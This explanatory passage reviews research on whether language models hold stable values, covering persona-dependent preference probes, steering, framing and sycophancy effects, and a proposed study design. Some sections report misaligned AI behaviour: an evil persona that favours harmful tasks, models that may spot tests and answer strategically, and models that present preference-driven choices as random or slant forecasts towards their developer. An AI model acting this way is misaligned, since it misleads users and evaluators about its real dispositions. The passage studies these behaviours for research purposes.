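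The words belonged to the user, so the Assistant wasn't speaking. The network itself may have acquired the preference, or the Assistant's traits may have leaked into everything the network writes. Such leakage could also help explain why some values persisted in Lee and colleagues' role-plays. But when Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a computer file, much as a base model would. An agent with firm goals of its own should show more signs of them outside the chat format. Marks and colleagues don't think these observations settle the matter.

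### Who would hold the values

Whether unstable answers count against a value depends partly on whose value it would be. We would interpret the 85 honest and 15 loyal recommendations in the expenses case quite differently if the value belonged to the model than if it belonged to a persona the model simulates.

| Possible holder | What it is | The 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network, across all its conversations | One holder with a mixed record |
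| Instance | One model in one conversation | 100 holders, with one answer each |
| Thread | One conversation, even if the provider switches models | The same 100 holders, if no switch occurs |
| Instance-persona | One persona within one conversation | At least 100 holders |
| Model-persona | One persona wherever it appears in a model | Perhaps two holders, one honest and one loyal |

Chalmers favours the thread. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he rejects the model partly because its behaviour varies so much between contexts that no coherent set of beliefs and desires fits it. He also rejects the hardware, because a provider may spread one conversation over several servers and run many conversations on each.

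Beckmann and Butlin prefer the instance to the thread because a new model that takes over a conversation receives the text but has to build its own internal states. In their example, Claude was writing a line to rhyme with "grab it". A representation of "rabbit" became active before Claude wrote the first word, and it steered the words that followed. A different model taking over mid-line might aim for another ending. Similarly, a new model could continue a conversation about the expenses but rank honesty and loyalty differently.

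Unlike the thread or the instance, the model-persona can hold a value that lasts from one conversation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin, who propose this view and the instance-persona view as serious alternatives, imagine a user who has grown attached to a persona and loses the account. The user starts again with the same model and gets it to take on the same character. It seems natural to call this recovering the persona, although the new conversation contains no memory of the old one. The main objection to the view is that, without shared memory, only similarity connects the persona's separate appearances. But similarity may be enough for values, because predicting a model's advice depends on whether the same disposition returns, and it could return without any memory of earlier conversations.

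The 15 loyal answers can reveal a second holder of values only if they come from a character that researchers could recognise elsewhere. Beckmann and Butlin see partial evidence for three such personas in current models: the Assistant, a malicious character and one that claims to be conscious. They also mention an internal signal of preference that changes with the persona. If characters instead blend into one another without boundaries, there is no definite number of personas, and the sum in the mixture formula is only a convenient approximation.

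Whether values belong to the model or to a persona matters less to a firm that uses the model, because its customers will get whichever persona answers. Even if the Assistant always recommended honesty, the firm would still need to know how often another persona replies instead. Developers are trying to make that rare. Beckmann and Butlin note that if training ever left a model with only one persona, the model and the persona would be the same holder of values. A mixture of personas could not then explain any remaining flips between framings.

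## What a model's internal representations of preference show

If reversing the options in the expenses case flips a model's answer, the answers alone can't show whether the prompt distorted a fixed ranking, the persona changed, or the model had no ranking. Activity inside the network might show which happened, because an internal ranking could stay the same in both orders or reverse along with the answer.

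### Reading a preference and testing whether it matters

As a model processes text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\hat\mu = w \cdot x + b$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, $w$ the list of weights, $b$ a constant and $\hat\mu$ the predicted strength of preference. Researchers fit $w$ and $b$ so that the predictions match preferences measured from the model's choices, then test the probe on choices they didn't use for fitting.

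An accurate probe may still be reading something that plays no part in the choice. If a model usually prefers coding to essays, a probe could do well just by detecting which tasks involve code. Researchers therefore also try steering, which means adding the probe's direction to the activations while the model runs:

$$x' = x + c\,n\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

where $n$ is the typical size of the activations at that layer and $c$ sets the strength of the push. If the model's choices follow $c$, the direction can influence them. Whether it normally does is a separate matter, because an artificial push may act on parts of the network that the model doesn't ordinarily use for choosing.

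### From task choices to a preference direction

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, used both methods on two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They showed each model two tasks at a time and had it choose one to complete. The 6,000 tasks included real chatbot requests, competition mathematics and requests for help with something harmful. They fitted a utility for each task from these choices, as Mazeika and colleagues had done for outcomes, and trained a probe to predict that utility from activations at the boundary between the user's message and the reply.

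| Test | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with utilities of new tasks | 0.867 | 0.943 |
| The same, on topics left out of training | 0.834 | 0.872 |
| Target task ranked first of 50 after a one-sentence change | 36 of 40 | 26 of 28 |
| Harmful tasks score above benign ones under an "evil" persona | Yes, when read after the reply | No |
| Change in choices from steering, at $c = \pm 0.05$ | 94 points | 6 points |

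The order of the two tasks was random, so a habit of picking the first one could not have produced these utilities. Gilg and colleagues also trained a probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate model that turns text into numbers and had no part in the choices. This probe predicted the utilities less well than the first probe did, and the gap was larger on new topics. A task's content therefore explains some of the first probe's success but probably not all of it.

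Better evidence comes from changing the preference while keeping the task the same. When a prompt told the model that it adored or hated cheese, the changes in the probe's scores for cheese-related tasks correlated at about 0.95 with the changes in the model's choices. The correlation was still 0.88 in a harder version, where the prompt told the model that it loved cheese and disliked mathematics, or the reverse, and the task was a mathematics problem about cheese. The one-sentence test in the table used a ten-sentence biography in which only the last sentence changed, for example from finding talks on AI fascinating to finding them dull. The matching task was usually the one whose probe score rose most.

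The results show that the models have some internal quantity that tracks what they currently favour. This counts against the explanation that models have no values, at least the version in which layout and chance determine every choice. But a preference for cheese that appears and disappears with one sentence isn't lasting enough to be a value.

That quantity may be broader than preference, because Gilg and colleagues' probe, trained only on task choices, also separated true statements from false ones. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (Lu, Song and Wang, 2025) reports a similar result in Qwen2.5-14B. The main direction along which the model's activations varied as it judged 175 statements on subjects such as abortion was almost the same as one that separated true from false claims about alphabetical order. A high reading could therefore mean that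 the model favours something or that it judges it correct, and the difference matters for a question about values.

Language models don't seem to have separate mechanisms for moral judgments either. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, tested 14 open models on 227 pairs of short phrases, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. They located the attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier words) that most affected moral verdicts. These heads contributed just as much to verdicts about manners, prudence, taste and reasoning. Many internal features that had looked moral mostly responded to the word "morally" in the prompt. The models represented which standard a question was about, but removing that information weakened moral verdicts by only a few per cent. A probe that detects approval on a moral question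 may therefore not be detecting a moral value.

### Steering works in one model and fails in the other

To steer Gemma, Gilg and colleagues added the direction to the words of one task, A, and subtracted it from the words of the other, B. As they raised the strength from −0.06 to +0.06, the chance that Gemma chose A rose from about 1% to about 99%. They ran every pair in both orders, and a random direction of the same size had no effect. They picked this range of strengths after looking at the results, and about a quarter of the 150 test pairs contained a task they had already used for tuning. Neither problem could plausibly create an effect this large.

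In Qwen, the probe predicted preferences more accurately, but steering barely moved the choices. The Qwen test was a pilot with only ten pairs of tasks. Qwen also processes each token with only some parts of its network, which may make steering along one direction less effective. Even so, this is a clear case in which a researcher can read a preference but can't use the reading to change what the model does.

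When Gilg and colleagues removed the direction from Gemma's activations, the model made the same choice in 98% to 99% of pairs. Steering along the direction can therefore change a choice, but Gemma doesn't need the direction to make one. Gilg and colleagues think that the computation is spread over many directions, so the others can make up for the loss. Alternatively, the direction may normally have little effect and change choices only when researchers steer strongly along it. The steering result is therefore encouraging but inconclusive evidence that the direction meets the use requirement that Herrmann and Levinstein set for beliefs.

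### When the model plays a villain

Gilg and colleagues then had Gemma play Damien Kross, a character who enjoys cruelty and finds constructive work disgusting. They took 500 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic, and wrote the start of a reply that complied. The harmful tasks scored 4.52 points below the harmless ones under the default Assistant, but 1.15 points above them under the evil persona. The text encoder's probe scored the harmful tasks lower under both, by 3.23 points under the Assistant and 1.01 under the evil persona.

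A persona called Aura, which claims to have experiences of its own, narrowed the gap without reversing it, so a persona prompt alone isn't enough to reverse it. The clean reversal also appeared in only one setting. In Qwen, and in Gemma when the researchers read the probe before the reply, the gap shrank towards zero but didn't change sign.

If Gemma had kept a single ranking and the persona prompt had only distorted its answers, the harmful tasks should have kept scoring lower. Instead, the evaluation itself changed in this setting, as the persona explanation predicts. The evil persona seems to represent its preferences internally in the same way as the Assistant, although it favours different tasks.

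That reading assumes that the direction means the same thing under both personas, which may not hold. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found directions in Gemma 3 27B that separated factual from false answers and ethical from unethical ones. Both directions reversed after a prompt announcing "opposite day" and a few examples. They suspected that the directions tracked which answer was appropriate in context. They retrained the factual probe to classify answers correctly despite opposite day, and it then stayed accurate on general science questions through long role-plays. But its readings still reversed on questions about the subject of the role-play, such as whether the model has conscious experiences.

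The evil persona's scores might similarly reflect which task suits the character. Gilg and colleagues reply that steering could make the evil persona choose harmless tasks, against its instructions. So the direction doesn't simply make the model more obedient to its persona prompt, but it could still mark a particular task as the suitable choice, because the researchers added it to the harmless task's own words. Stronger evidence against this objection comes from versions of Llama 3.1 8B that got their characters through extra training and needed no persona prompt. A probe trained on the ordinary model predicted each character's preferences better than the ordinary model's own preferences did.

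### How much the personas share

The same comparison across prompted personas is Gilg and colleagues' main evidence for a shared mechanism. They measured the preferences of seven personas in Gemma: the Assistant, Aura, a mathematician, a strategist, a contrarian, a slacker and the evil persona. The Assistant's utilities correlated with the evil persona's at −0.15. If the probe trained on the Assistant had only tracked the Assistant's preferences, its predictions should have correlated with the evil persona's preferences at about the same level. Instead they correlated at 0.24. Probes beat this baseline, the correlation between the two personas' utilities, in all 42 combinations of training on one persona and testing on another.

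A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's preferences, so the prediction is weak even though it improves on the baseline. Among the six other personas, a probe's predictions matched the preferences of the persona it was trained on better than those of the persona it was applied to, with average correlations of 0.67 and 0.43. Training on four personas instead of one, with the same number of tasks, raised the average transfer from 0.49 to 0.71, which suggests that the personas share part of the mechanism and that data from a single persona is poor at identifying the shared part.

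Steering with the Assistant's direction transferred more strongly, moving choices from about 5% to 95% on average under the six other personas. In open conversation, positive steering made the evil persona more evil but left the Assistant's evilness at the bottom of the rating scale. The direction's effect therefore depends on the persona, and the direction has no fixed content such as "cause harm".

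If so, the persona and distortion explanations could both be true. A model could have one way of evaluating options, with the persona determining what counts as good, and the format could still distort the result before the model answers. Values, in the sense of lasting rankings, would then belong to the persona.

Gilg and colleagues also looked for a preference common to all the personas, which one might expect if a single agent were playing every part. After allowing for the two personas in each test, the probes' remaining errors leaned towards several personas about equally, and the lean towards the Assistant was not the strongest. So the Assistant doesn't seem to be the agent playing the others. The test provides little evidence about an agent whose preferences resemble those of none of the seven personas, or don't concern which task to complete.

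Whether personas share a representation of preference may also depend on how they are created. When Gilg and colleagues trained a version of Qwen to be a sadist, instead of asking it to play one, a probe trained on either the sadist's or the Assistant's preferences barely predicted the other's. They can't say whether the extra training, the larger model or both caused the difference.

### How firmly the Assistant holds

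If a model's evaluations depend on its persona, it matters how easily a prompt can move the model away from the Assistant persona. *The Assistant Axis* measured this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers had each model play 275 roles and recorded its average activations in each. They defined the axis as the Assistant's average activations minus the average across the roles. It lies close to the main direction along which the roles differ, with evaluators and consultants near the Assistant's end and ghosts and bards at the other. The axis seems to exist before a model is trained to be the Assistant, since Anthropic reports that base models already associate it with therapists, consultants and coaches.

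In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, models stayed near the Assistant end of the axis when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away from it when the user was in emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. The content of the latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. The researchers conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant.

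The result about the latest message matters most for framing tests. Because a model's position follows the latest message so closely, one message might be enough to change its persona, which would be unlikely if the persona changed only gradually. But the messages in these conversations differed in subject and tone far more than two versions of a multiple-choice question do, and short, bounded requests were among those that kept models' positions stable.

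The three models are also not frontier models, and the researchers did not test any of them with extended reasoning. The researchers doubt that a single straight line captures everything about the Assistant.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments shows what happens inside a model when a neutral rewording flips its answer to a value question. Persona prompts are not neutral rewordings. An instruction to enjoy cruelty should change which tasks a character prefers, so a changed reading under that prompt doesn't show what reversing a list of options would do. Choosing between a coding problem and a short story is also quite different from choosing between honesty and loyalty.

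Lu and colleagues asked a model to judge the same statements in two formats, once by supporting or opposing them and once by rating them from 0 to 9. The main directions from the two formats correlated at 0.76 in the best layer. The model seems to use a similar scale in both formats, but it could still place a particular statement at different points on that scale depending on the format.

Hwang and colleagues tracked which answer three small models favoured at each layer as they processed reframed dilemmas. Cases where reframing changed the final answer diverged from cases where it didn't only in the middle to final layers. This is consistent with an evaluation that stays stable until the framing disturbs it in later layers. But the method detects only the emerging answer, so the same pattern could appear if the framing had changed the evaluation much earlier, before an answer began to form.

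In *StateSwap*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave two models factual questions and asked either which options were correct or which were incorrect. They ended each prompt with a new token that had no learned meaning. The activations at that token differed between the two framings, mostly in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped these activations between framings without changing the text, some answers changed, and the sets of questions the model got right under each framing overlapped more. In GLM-4-9B, the overlap on a set of academic questions rose from 73% to 78%. So a framing can change a model's activations in a way that affects its answer. The study didn't measure whether the model's underlying view of each option stayed the same.

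A model's internal representation of its preferences might not stay stable when a question is reframed. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained probes on the internal representations of ten models to separate true statements from false ones, then altered the statements with typos, unusual word order or translation. The probes separated the two less well as the text became more unfamiliar, even when the researchers trained new probes on the altered text. If representations of plain facts degrade like this, a ranking of honesty and loyalty may degrade too. Most framing tests use fluent sentences, though, which should degrade the representations less than typos do.

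For the missing experiment, researchers would first need a probe that predicts a model's choices in many dilemmas and changes those choices when they steer with it. They would then take new dilemmas in which swapping the options or their labels flips the answer, and compare the probe's readings for each option before and after the swap. They would make the same comparison for dilemmas whose answers don't flip, and across repeated runs of identical prompts, to measure how much the readings vary anyway. They would also record the model's position on the Assistant axis to check whether any change in the readings came with a change of persona.

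What a probe shows depends on where in the prompt researchers read the activations. Gilg and colleagues copied Gemma's activations at the end of the user's message from one prompt into another that listed the same tasks in reverse order, and this flipped more than half of its choices. In a smaller test, some of the effect remained when they replaced both tasks with unrelated ones, so the activations at that point partly encode whether to pick the first or second task. A probe's reading there might reverse simply because the model has already chosen an answer. It would be safer to probe the words of the options, in the middle layers where steering worked best.

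The training data could also give a misleadingly stable result. If researchers train the probe on both orders of every dilemma and give both the same averaged score, the probe learns to ignore order and may do so even when the model does not. To avoid this, they would need to train it on one order and test it on the other.

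## Observations that tell the explanations apart

Most framing tests report how many answers changed, and that number can't identify the cause. Suppose researchers put 100 dilemmas between honesty and loyalty to a model in two versions, and 20 answers change. Five invented models could all produce this result:

- A coin-tossing model has no view on 40 of the dilemmas and answers those at random. Two tosses differ half the time, so about 20 answers change.
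- A cue-following model takes whichever option comes first in 20 dilemmas, and the second version swaps the order. In the other 80 it takes the longer option, which is the same in both versions.
- A ranking model supports the honest option with a strength spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the dilemmas. One version needs a strength of 0.4 to produce an honest answer and the other needs 0.6, so the 20 dilemmas in between change.
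- A persona model contains two characters who disagree on every dilemma. One answers in a share $w$ of conversations and the other in the rest.
- A yes-saying model gets a question, such as "Should I tell my manager the truth?", and then its reverse, "Should I cover for my friend?" In 20 dilemmas it says yes to both.

For the persona model, two fresh conversations bring out different characters with probability $2w(1-w)$. Setting this to 20% gives

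$$2w(1-w) = 0.2, \qquad w = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+\sqrt{0.6}\right) \approx 0.89$$

so one character answers about 89% of the time and the other 11%.

The flip rate is also a poor measure of how many questions a model has a view on. The coin-tossing model has no view on 40 of the dilemmas, the cue-following model has no view on any of the 100, and the ranking model has a view on nearly all of them.

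### Repeats, directions and near-ties

When the first version is repeated in fresh conversations, the coin-tossing and persona models again change about 20 answers, and the other three models change none. With more repeats, the coin-tossing model gives the same answer every time on 60 dilemmas and splits evenly on the other 40, while the persona model splits 89 to 11 on all 100.

Real personas would agree on many dilemmas, which makes that pattern harder to see. Several answers from one conversation are then more useful, because they would be correlated if a persona lasted through the conversation but not if each answer were an independent random choice.

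A new wording might also change which character usually answers. If it swapped the two characters' chances of answering, 80% of answers would differ between the two wordings, but still only 20% would differ between repeats of the same wording.

The direction of the flips helps distinguish the three models whose answers never change when a prompt is repeated. The ranking model's flips all go from honesty to loyalty, because the second version requires more support for honesty. The cue-following model's flips depend on the position of the options, so they will go both ways if the researchers put the honest option first in half of the dilemmas. The yes-saying model chooses whichever option "yes" stands for.

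Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measure that last habit by asking whether an act was wrong and, separately, whether it was acceptable:

$$\beta = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{wrong?}) + P(\text{yes} \mid \text{acceptable?}) - 1$$

$\beta$ is the share of items with two yeses minus the share with two noes. A consistent respondent says yes to exactly one of the two questions, so its $\beta$ is 0. The yes-saying model has a $\beta$ of 0.2. A model that said yes twice on 10 dilemmas and no twice on another 10 would have the same flip rate but a $\beta$ of 0. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) measures order effects item by item because opposite effects can cancel in the average.

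The formula also shows a lean towards "yes" in four of the five models tested in Braun (2025), *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*. On the paper's 3,394 English legal questions, the "agree" and "disagree" versions together give a $\beta$ of 0.20 to 0.30 for these four, which include Llama 3.3 70B, and −0.02 for GPT-4o. Braun had concluded that in English the models lean towards "no", whatever "no" means. That conclusion came from comparing the number of times a model answered "no" when asked whether it disagreed that a clause was valid with the number of times it had called a clause void. These are opposite answers, because a model that thinks a clause is valid should say "no" when asked whether it disagrees.

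Researchers can also check whether the flips fall on near-ties, as the ranking model predicts. Huang and Zhang asked eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for 21 separate verdicts on each of 240 short moral stories. They then had a simulated user voice the opposite opinion. In the ten models they pooled, the disagreement changed verdicts about 40 percentage points more often when at least 4 of the 21 verdicts had gone against the majority than when all 21 agreed. Flips in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study were also concentrated on near-ties.

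This pattern fits both a distorted ranking and random answers, because items answered at random also split evenly on repeats and flip most often. Changing the stakes distinguishes the two. A much larger bill for the dinner on expenses should shift the answers towards honesty if the model ranks the options as nearly tied, but should make no difference if it answers at random.

Unanimous verdicts are also weaker evidence of a firm view than they seem. A model with as much as a 13% chance of giving the other verdict each time could still give the same verdict 21 times in a row. In the three models that the user's opinion moved most, about half of the total effect came from stories with unanimous verdicts. This is partly because most stories had unanimous verdicts, and it may also be because some of those verdicts were not firm.

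### What each explanation predicts

A dagger (†) marks a prediction that at least one other explanation shares, so only the unmarked cells single out an explanation.

| Observation | No values: random | No values: cues | Distorting prompts | Personas | Bad instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats of one prompt | Unstable† | Stable† | Stable except near ties | Unstable if the prompt suits several personas† | Stable† |
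| Link between answers in one conversation | None† | None† | None† | Strong | None† |
| Prediction in unseen frames | Fails | Works from cues alone | Works from one ranking | Works once the persona is known | Works only for similar items |
| Better instrument | No ranking appears† | No ranking appears† | Steadier ranking† | A ranking for each persona | Steadier ranking† |
| Internal readout of preference | No stable ranking† | No stable ranking† | Same ranking in every frame | Ranking changes with the persona | May be stable but differs from the score |
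| Transfer to behaviour | None† | None† | Corrected answers predict it | Only under the same persona | Old scores fail, better ones work |

Researchers will find it hard to tell whether prompts are distorting a model's real ranking of values or the questions are measuring its values badly unless they look at its behaviour. Better questions should give steadier answers in both cases, but the average of the original answers will predict what the model does elsewhere only if the prompts were distorting a real ranking.

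The cells in the second row apply only if each conversation starts from the same ranking. Smolin and Wilder found that reasoning about a case can change the belief behind the answers, and a changed ranking would link answers in the same way as a persona would. A test for personas therefore shouldn't let the model discuss the dilemmas beforehand.

The readout row requires a working probe. Gilg and colleagues have one for task choices, but nobody has yet shown that its reading stays stable when a neutral rewording flips a moral answer. A failure to transfer is also ambiguous. In Slama and colleagues' study, models' preference rankings predicted their donation advice well but their effort hardly at all, so researchers should decide in advance which behaviour a value ought to affect.

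### A study that could separate them

One study could collect most of these observations together.

1. Write 60 dilemmas in which honesty conflicts with loyalty, and give each a version with low stakes and one with high stakes.
2. Put every version into eight frames that differ in option order, labels and wording, with six for fitting and two for testing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires interchangeable prompts to measure the same thing and keep the same answer format. A switch from choosing to rating therefore needs its own comparison, because averaging over rewordings won't remove its effect.
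3. Save 20 conversation openings in which the model has talked about something unrelated, such as a broken printer. Copy each opening as often as needed and ask one question per copy, so that no answer can influence another. Openings matter because, as *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) reports, Llama 3.1 sometimes answered the same question differently after different conversations.
4. Ask every combination five times. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), repeated draws accounted for 10% to 34% of the variation, which a study with one draw per prompt would have blamed on the prompts or the models.
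5. Run everything again with "either is fine" as a third option, and analyse those answers separately.
6. Split the variation by source, then compare three fitted models on the two unused frames.
7. In separate conversations, give the model a related task, such as drafting the user's reply to the manager, and record whether the draft admits to the dinner.

Here are invented results for three dilemmas, two frames and two openings. The dilemmas are whether to tell a manager about a friend's dinner, a customer about a defect the firm is hiding, or a friend about a surprise party.

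| Honest answers (invented) | Opening 1, frame 1 | Opening 1, frame 2 | Opening 2, frame 1 | Opening 2, frame 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's dinner | 90% | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| Firm's defect | 50% | 30% | 90% | 70% |
| Surprise party | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Score each honest answer as 1 and each loyal answer as 0. Leaving out sources that are zero in this example, the variance of the answers splits into

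$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \sigma^2_{\text{dilemma}} + \sigma^2_{\text{frame}} + \sigma^2_{\text{dilemma}\times\text{frame}} + \sigma^2_{\text{dilemma}\times\text{opening}} + \sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}$$

Differences between dilemmas account for 22.6% of the total variation, the two frame terms together for 2.7%, the combination of dilemma and opening for 10.9%, and differences between repeats for 63.8%. The share from repeats is largest because these figures describe single answers, and averaging over repeats would shrink it.

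*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies generalizability theory to ratings by language models. The theory distinguishes conditions that only raise or lower all scores from those that change the order of the scores. The invented frames mostly raise or lower all scores. The openings change the order, though the overall share of honest answers stays the same. With the first opening, the model is more honest about the friend than about the firm, and with the second it is more honest about the firm. One would expect this pattern from two characters, a loyal employee and a loyal friend.

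If the researchers had used one opening for each frame, they would have mistaken this for a framing effect. *Brittlebench* (2026) treats its estimate of prompt sensitivity as an upper bound.

A large share of variance from the dilemmas wouldn't prove that the model has a value, because a habit of choosing the longer option could also produce that result. The same generalizability study includes a similar warning about prompts that all reward longer responses.

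The three fitted models predict answers in a third frame. The cue model can use position, labels, length and tone, but not the stakes. Since these cues are the same for all three dilemmas, it predicts the overall average for each. The ranking model assigns each dilemma a single strength that stays the same across openings. The persona model has two rankings and uses the other frames to infer which one applies in each opening.

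| Dilemma and opening (invented) | Cues only | One ranking | Two personas | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner, opening 1 | 43% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Defect, opening 1 | 43% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Party, opening 1 | 43% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Dinner, opening 2 | 43% | 60% | 40% | 30% |
| Defect, opening 2 | 43% | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Party, opening 2 | 43% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Average squared error | 0.099 | 0.043 | 0.003 | |

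The persona model has a much smaller error than the single ranking. If the observed shares had been 60%, 60% and 10% in both openings, the single ranking would have had no error and the persona model an error of 0.027, so the persona model's extra flexibility doesn't guarantee a better fit.

With only two openings, however, the two "personas" might just describe what happened in each. To support the persona explanation, the full study would need to show that two or three recurring rankings account for all 20 openings. It should also identify the persona in a new opening from the model's answers to some dilemmas, then use it to predict the answers to the others.

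The full design would produce 96,000 answers before the rerun with a third option, but many share a dilemma or an opening. Lin (2026) warns in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* that treating such answers as independent inflates significance. The margins of error should therefore reflect an effective sample closer to 60 dilemmas and 20 openings.

### Cues that point both ways

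*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil et al., 2026) used deliberate pressure to find patterns in models' moral choices that don't show up in averages. It tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, with and without reasoning. The models made each choice without a cue, with a cue favouring option A, and with the same cue favouring option B. A typical cue was "I personally would prefer to save" followed by one of the groups.

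Cues shifted choice rates by an average of 15.0 percentage points on questions about which group of people to save from death, 17.7 points on a social bias test called BBQ, and 12.3 points on everyday moral dilemmas. Repeating the questions without cues shifted the rates by only 1.1 to 2.5 points.

In one extreme case, DeepSeek chose one of two age groups 47% of the time without a cue, 2% with a cue against that group and 95% with a cue for it. The two cued rates average 48.5%, so a researcher who balanced the cues and reported only the average would have concluded that the cues had no effect.

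To compare the two directions, Blandfort and colleagues measure how far a cue moves the log-odds of the option it favours. In their worked example, a model saves the young 60% of the time. A cue for the young raises this to 80%, and a cue for the old raises the old group's share from 40% to 45%. The shifts are

$$\ln\frac{0.80}{0.20} - \ln\frac{0.60}{0.40} \approx 0.98, \qquad \ln\frac{0.45}{0.55} - \ln\frac{0.40}{0.60} \approx 0.20$$

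so the model is much easier to push towards the young. On the first two sets of choices, about 40% of the conditions that looked neutral without a cue had a significant imbalance of this kind.

A single fixed ranking could produce such an imbalance. Suppose a model firmly prefers A in 50 comparisons and slightly prefers B in another 50. It looks neutral overall, but a moderate push towards A changes 50 answers and an equal push towards B changes none. Researchers would need the results for individual comparisons to check for this.

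Backfires, in which a cue shifts choices in the opposite direction, are harder to reconcile with a fixed ranking and a simple push. They made up 17.7% of the significant effects in the life-saving choices and 10.5% in BBQ, but only 0.2% in the everyday dilemmas. In a small pilot, GPT-5.2 without reasoning decided which patients to treat first after a disaster. It chose those arriving on foot from a bus terminal over those arriving by private ambulance from a rich neighbourhood 47% of the time. This rose to 81% when a note said that the chief of emergency medicine preferred the patients on foot, and to 88% when the note said that the chief preferred the ambulance patients.

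A model that cared about fairness might well resist an instruction to put rich patients first. In the main experiment, the reasoning that models wrote before a backfire often mentioned discrimination or bias. If concern for fairness caused these backfires, they are evidence of a value. But the models may simply have learned to react against anything that looks like a bias test.

Asking the model about the cue doesn't settle which explanation is right. In 78% of the significant backfires that Blandfort and colleagues followed up, the model correctly identified the cue but said it had no effect.

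### Threats to the tests

Some framing cues carry moral information. A survey of what people prefer, or a chief physician's instruction, can be a reason to choose differently, so a model that ignored it wouldn't necessarily be more principled. Before using a pair of frames, researchers could show each version to a different group of people, ask them to list the facts and what is at stake, and drop the pair if the lists differ.

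Even minor rewordings need this check. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) asked 12 models ten questions from international values surveys in 30 versions. They added the spread of a model's answers across repeats to the spread across wordings, then divided the sum by the spread between models. This ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 combinations of model and question that they could score. On one question, changing "the role of God" back to the survey's own "How important is God" lowered the typical ratio from 1.45 to 0.95.

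The ratio also depends on how much the models disagree. If all 12 models gave nearly the same answer, even tiny variation across framings would push the ratio above 1. The ratio measures how well a question distinguishes between models, so a model could have a high ratio and still hold a clear view.

A model that is copying an earlier answer can look as if it has adopted a persona. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, isolated this copying in 22 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. Armstrong gave each model a question such as "Is chess a sport?", inserted a one-word answer in the model's own turn, and then asked a different question about the same topic. Changing only that word shifted the next answer, usually through a single direction in the model's activations. Removing the direction left at most 17% of the effect.

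Huang and Zhang found a similar pull toward earlier verdicts in larger models. When asked again, the models switched verdicts much less often than they would have if each answer were drawn afresh, even when the researchers had inserted an earlier verdict that the model rarely gave. The inserted verdict reduced switching to about 53% of the rate expected from fresh draws, and adding a rationale reduced it to about 40%.

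Asking each question in a separate conversation with the same opening rules out this kind of copying, but it could miss a persona that settles only once the model starts answering value questions. With open models, researchers could therefore also run ordinary conversations, remove Armstrong's direction and check whether the answers are still consistent with one another.

A model that recognises a test may also answer differently. It could notice that two questions are the same and deliberately answer them consistently, which would look like a stable value. To measure how far answers can shift, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, told nine models either to answer honestly or to make the best possible impression. The models played 50 characters with known personalities. On ordinary rating scales, telling the models to make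 a good impression moved the scores a long way towards the flattering end. The shift was much smaller when the models had to choose between statements that sounded equally good, and the scores still largely matched the characters.

Pairs matched in this way would also suit a study of honesty and loyalty, since both sound admirable. A model could still notice the test, but ordinary tasks, such as drafting the reply to the manager, are less likely to look like one. A model's response to an instruction to make a good impression also doesn't show how much it adjusts its answers without that instruction.

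Trained neutrality can hide a model's ranking altogether. Llama 3.1 8B refused Nguyen and Ahmad's questions on homosexuality and abortion in all 30 versions. Nguyen and Ahmad excluded these refusals because counting them as unchanging answers would have made the model look perfectly stable on the two topics where its view was least visible.

Indirect tasks can reveal preferences even when a model answers direct questions neutrally. In one experiment in *Value Leakage*, a user asked the model to pick at random between two leisure activities. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models tended to pick the activity they had said they preferred in a separate conversation, but mostly presented the choice as random. In another, Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic than when the user was thinking of investing in OpenAI.

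The leisure experiment is better evidence of transfer than Claude's bias towards Anthropic, because the researchers measured the preference separately from the behaviour. They inferred Claude's preference for Anthropic only from the biased answers. A proper test would need to measure that preference in other conversations and use it to predict the size of the bias.
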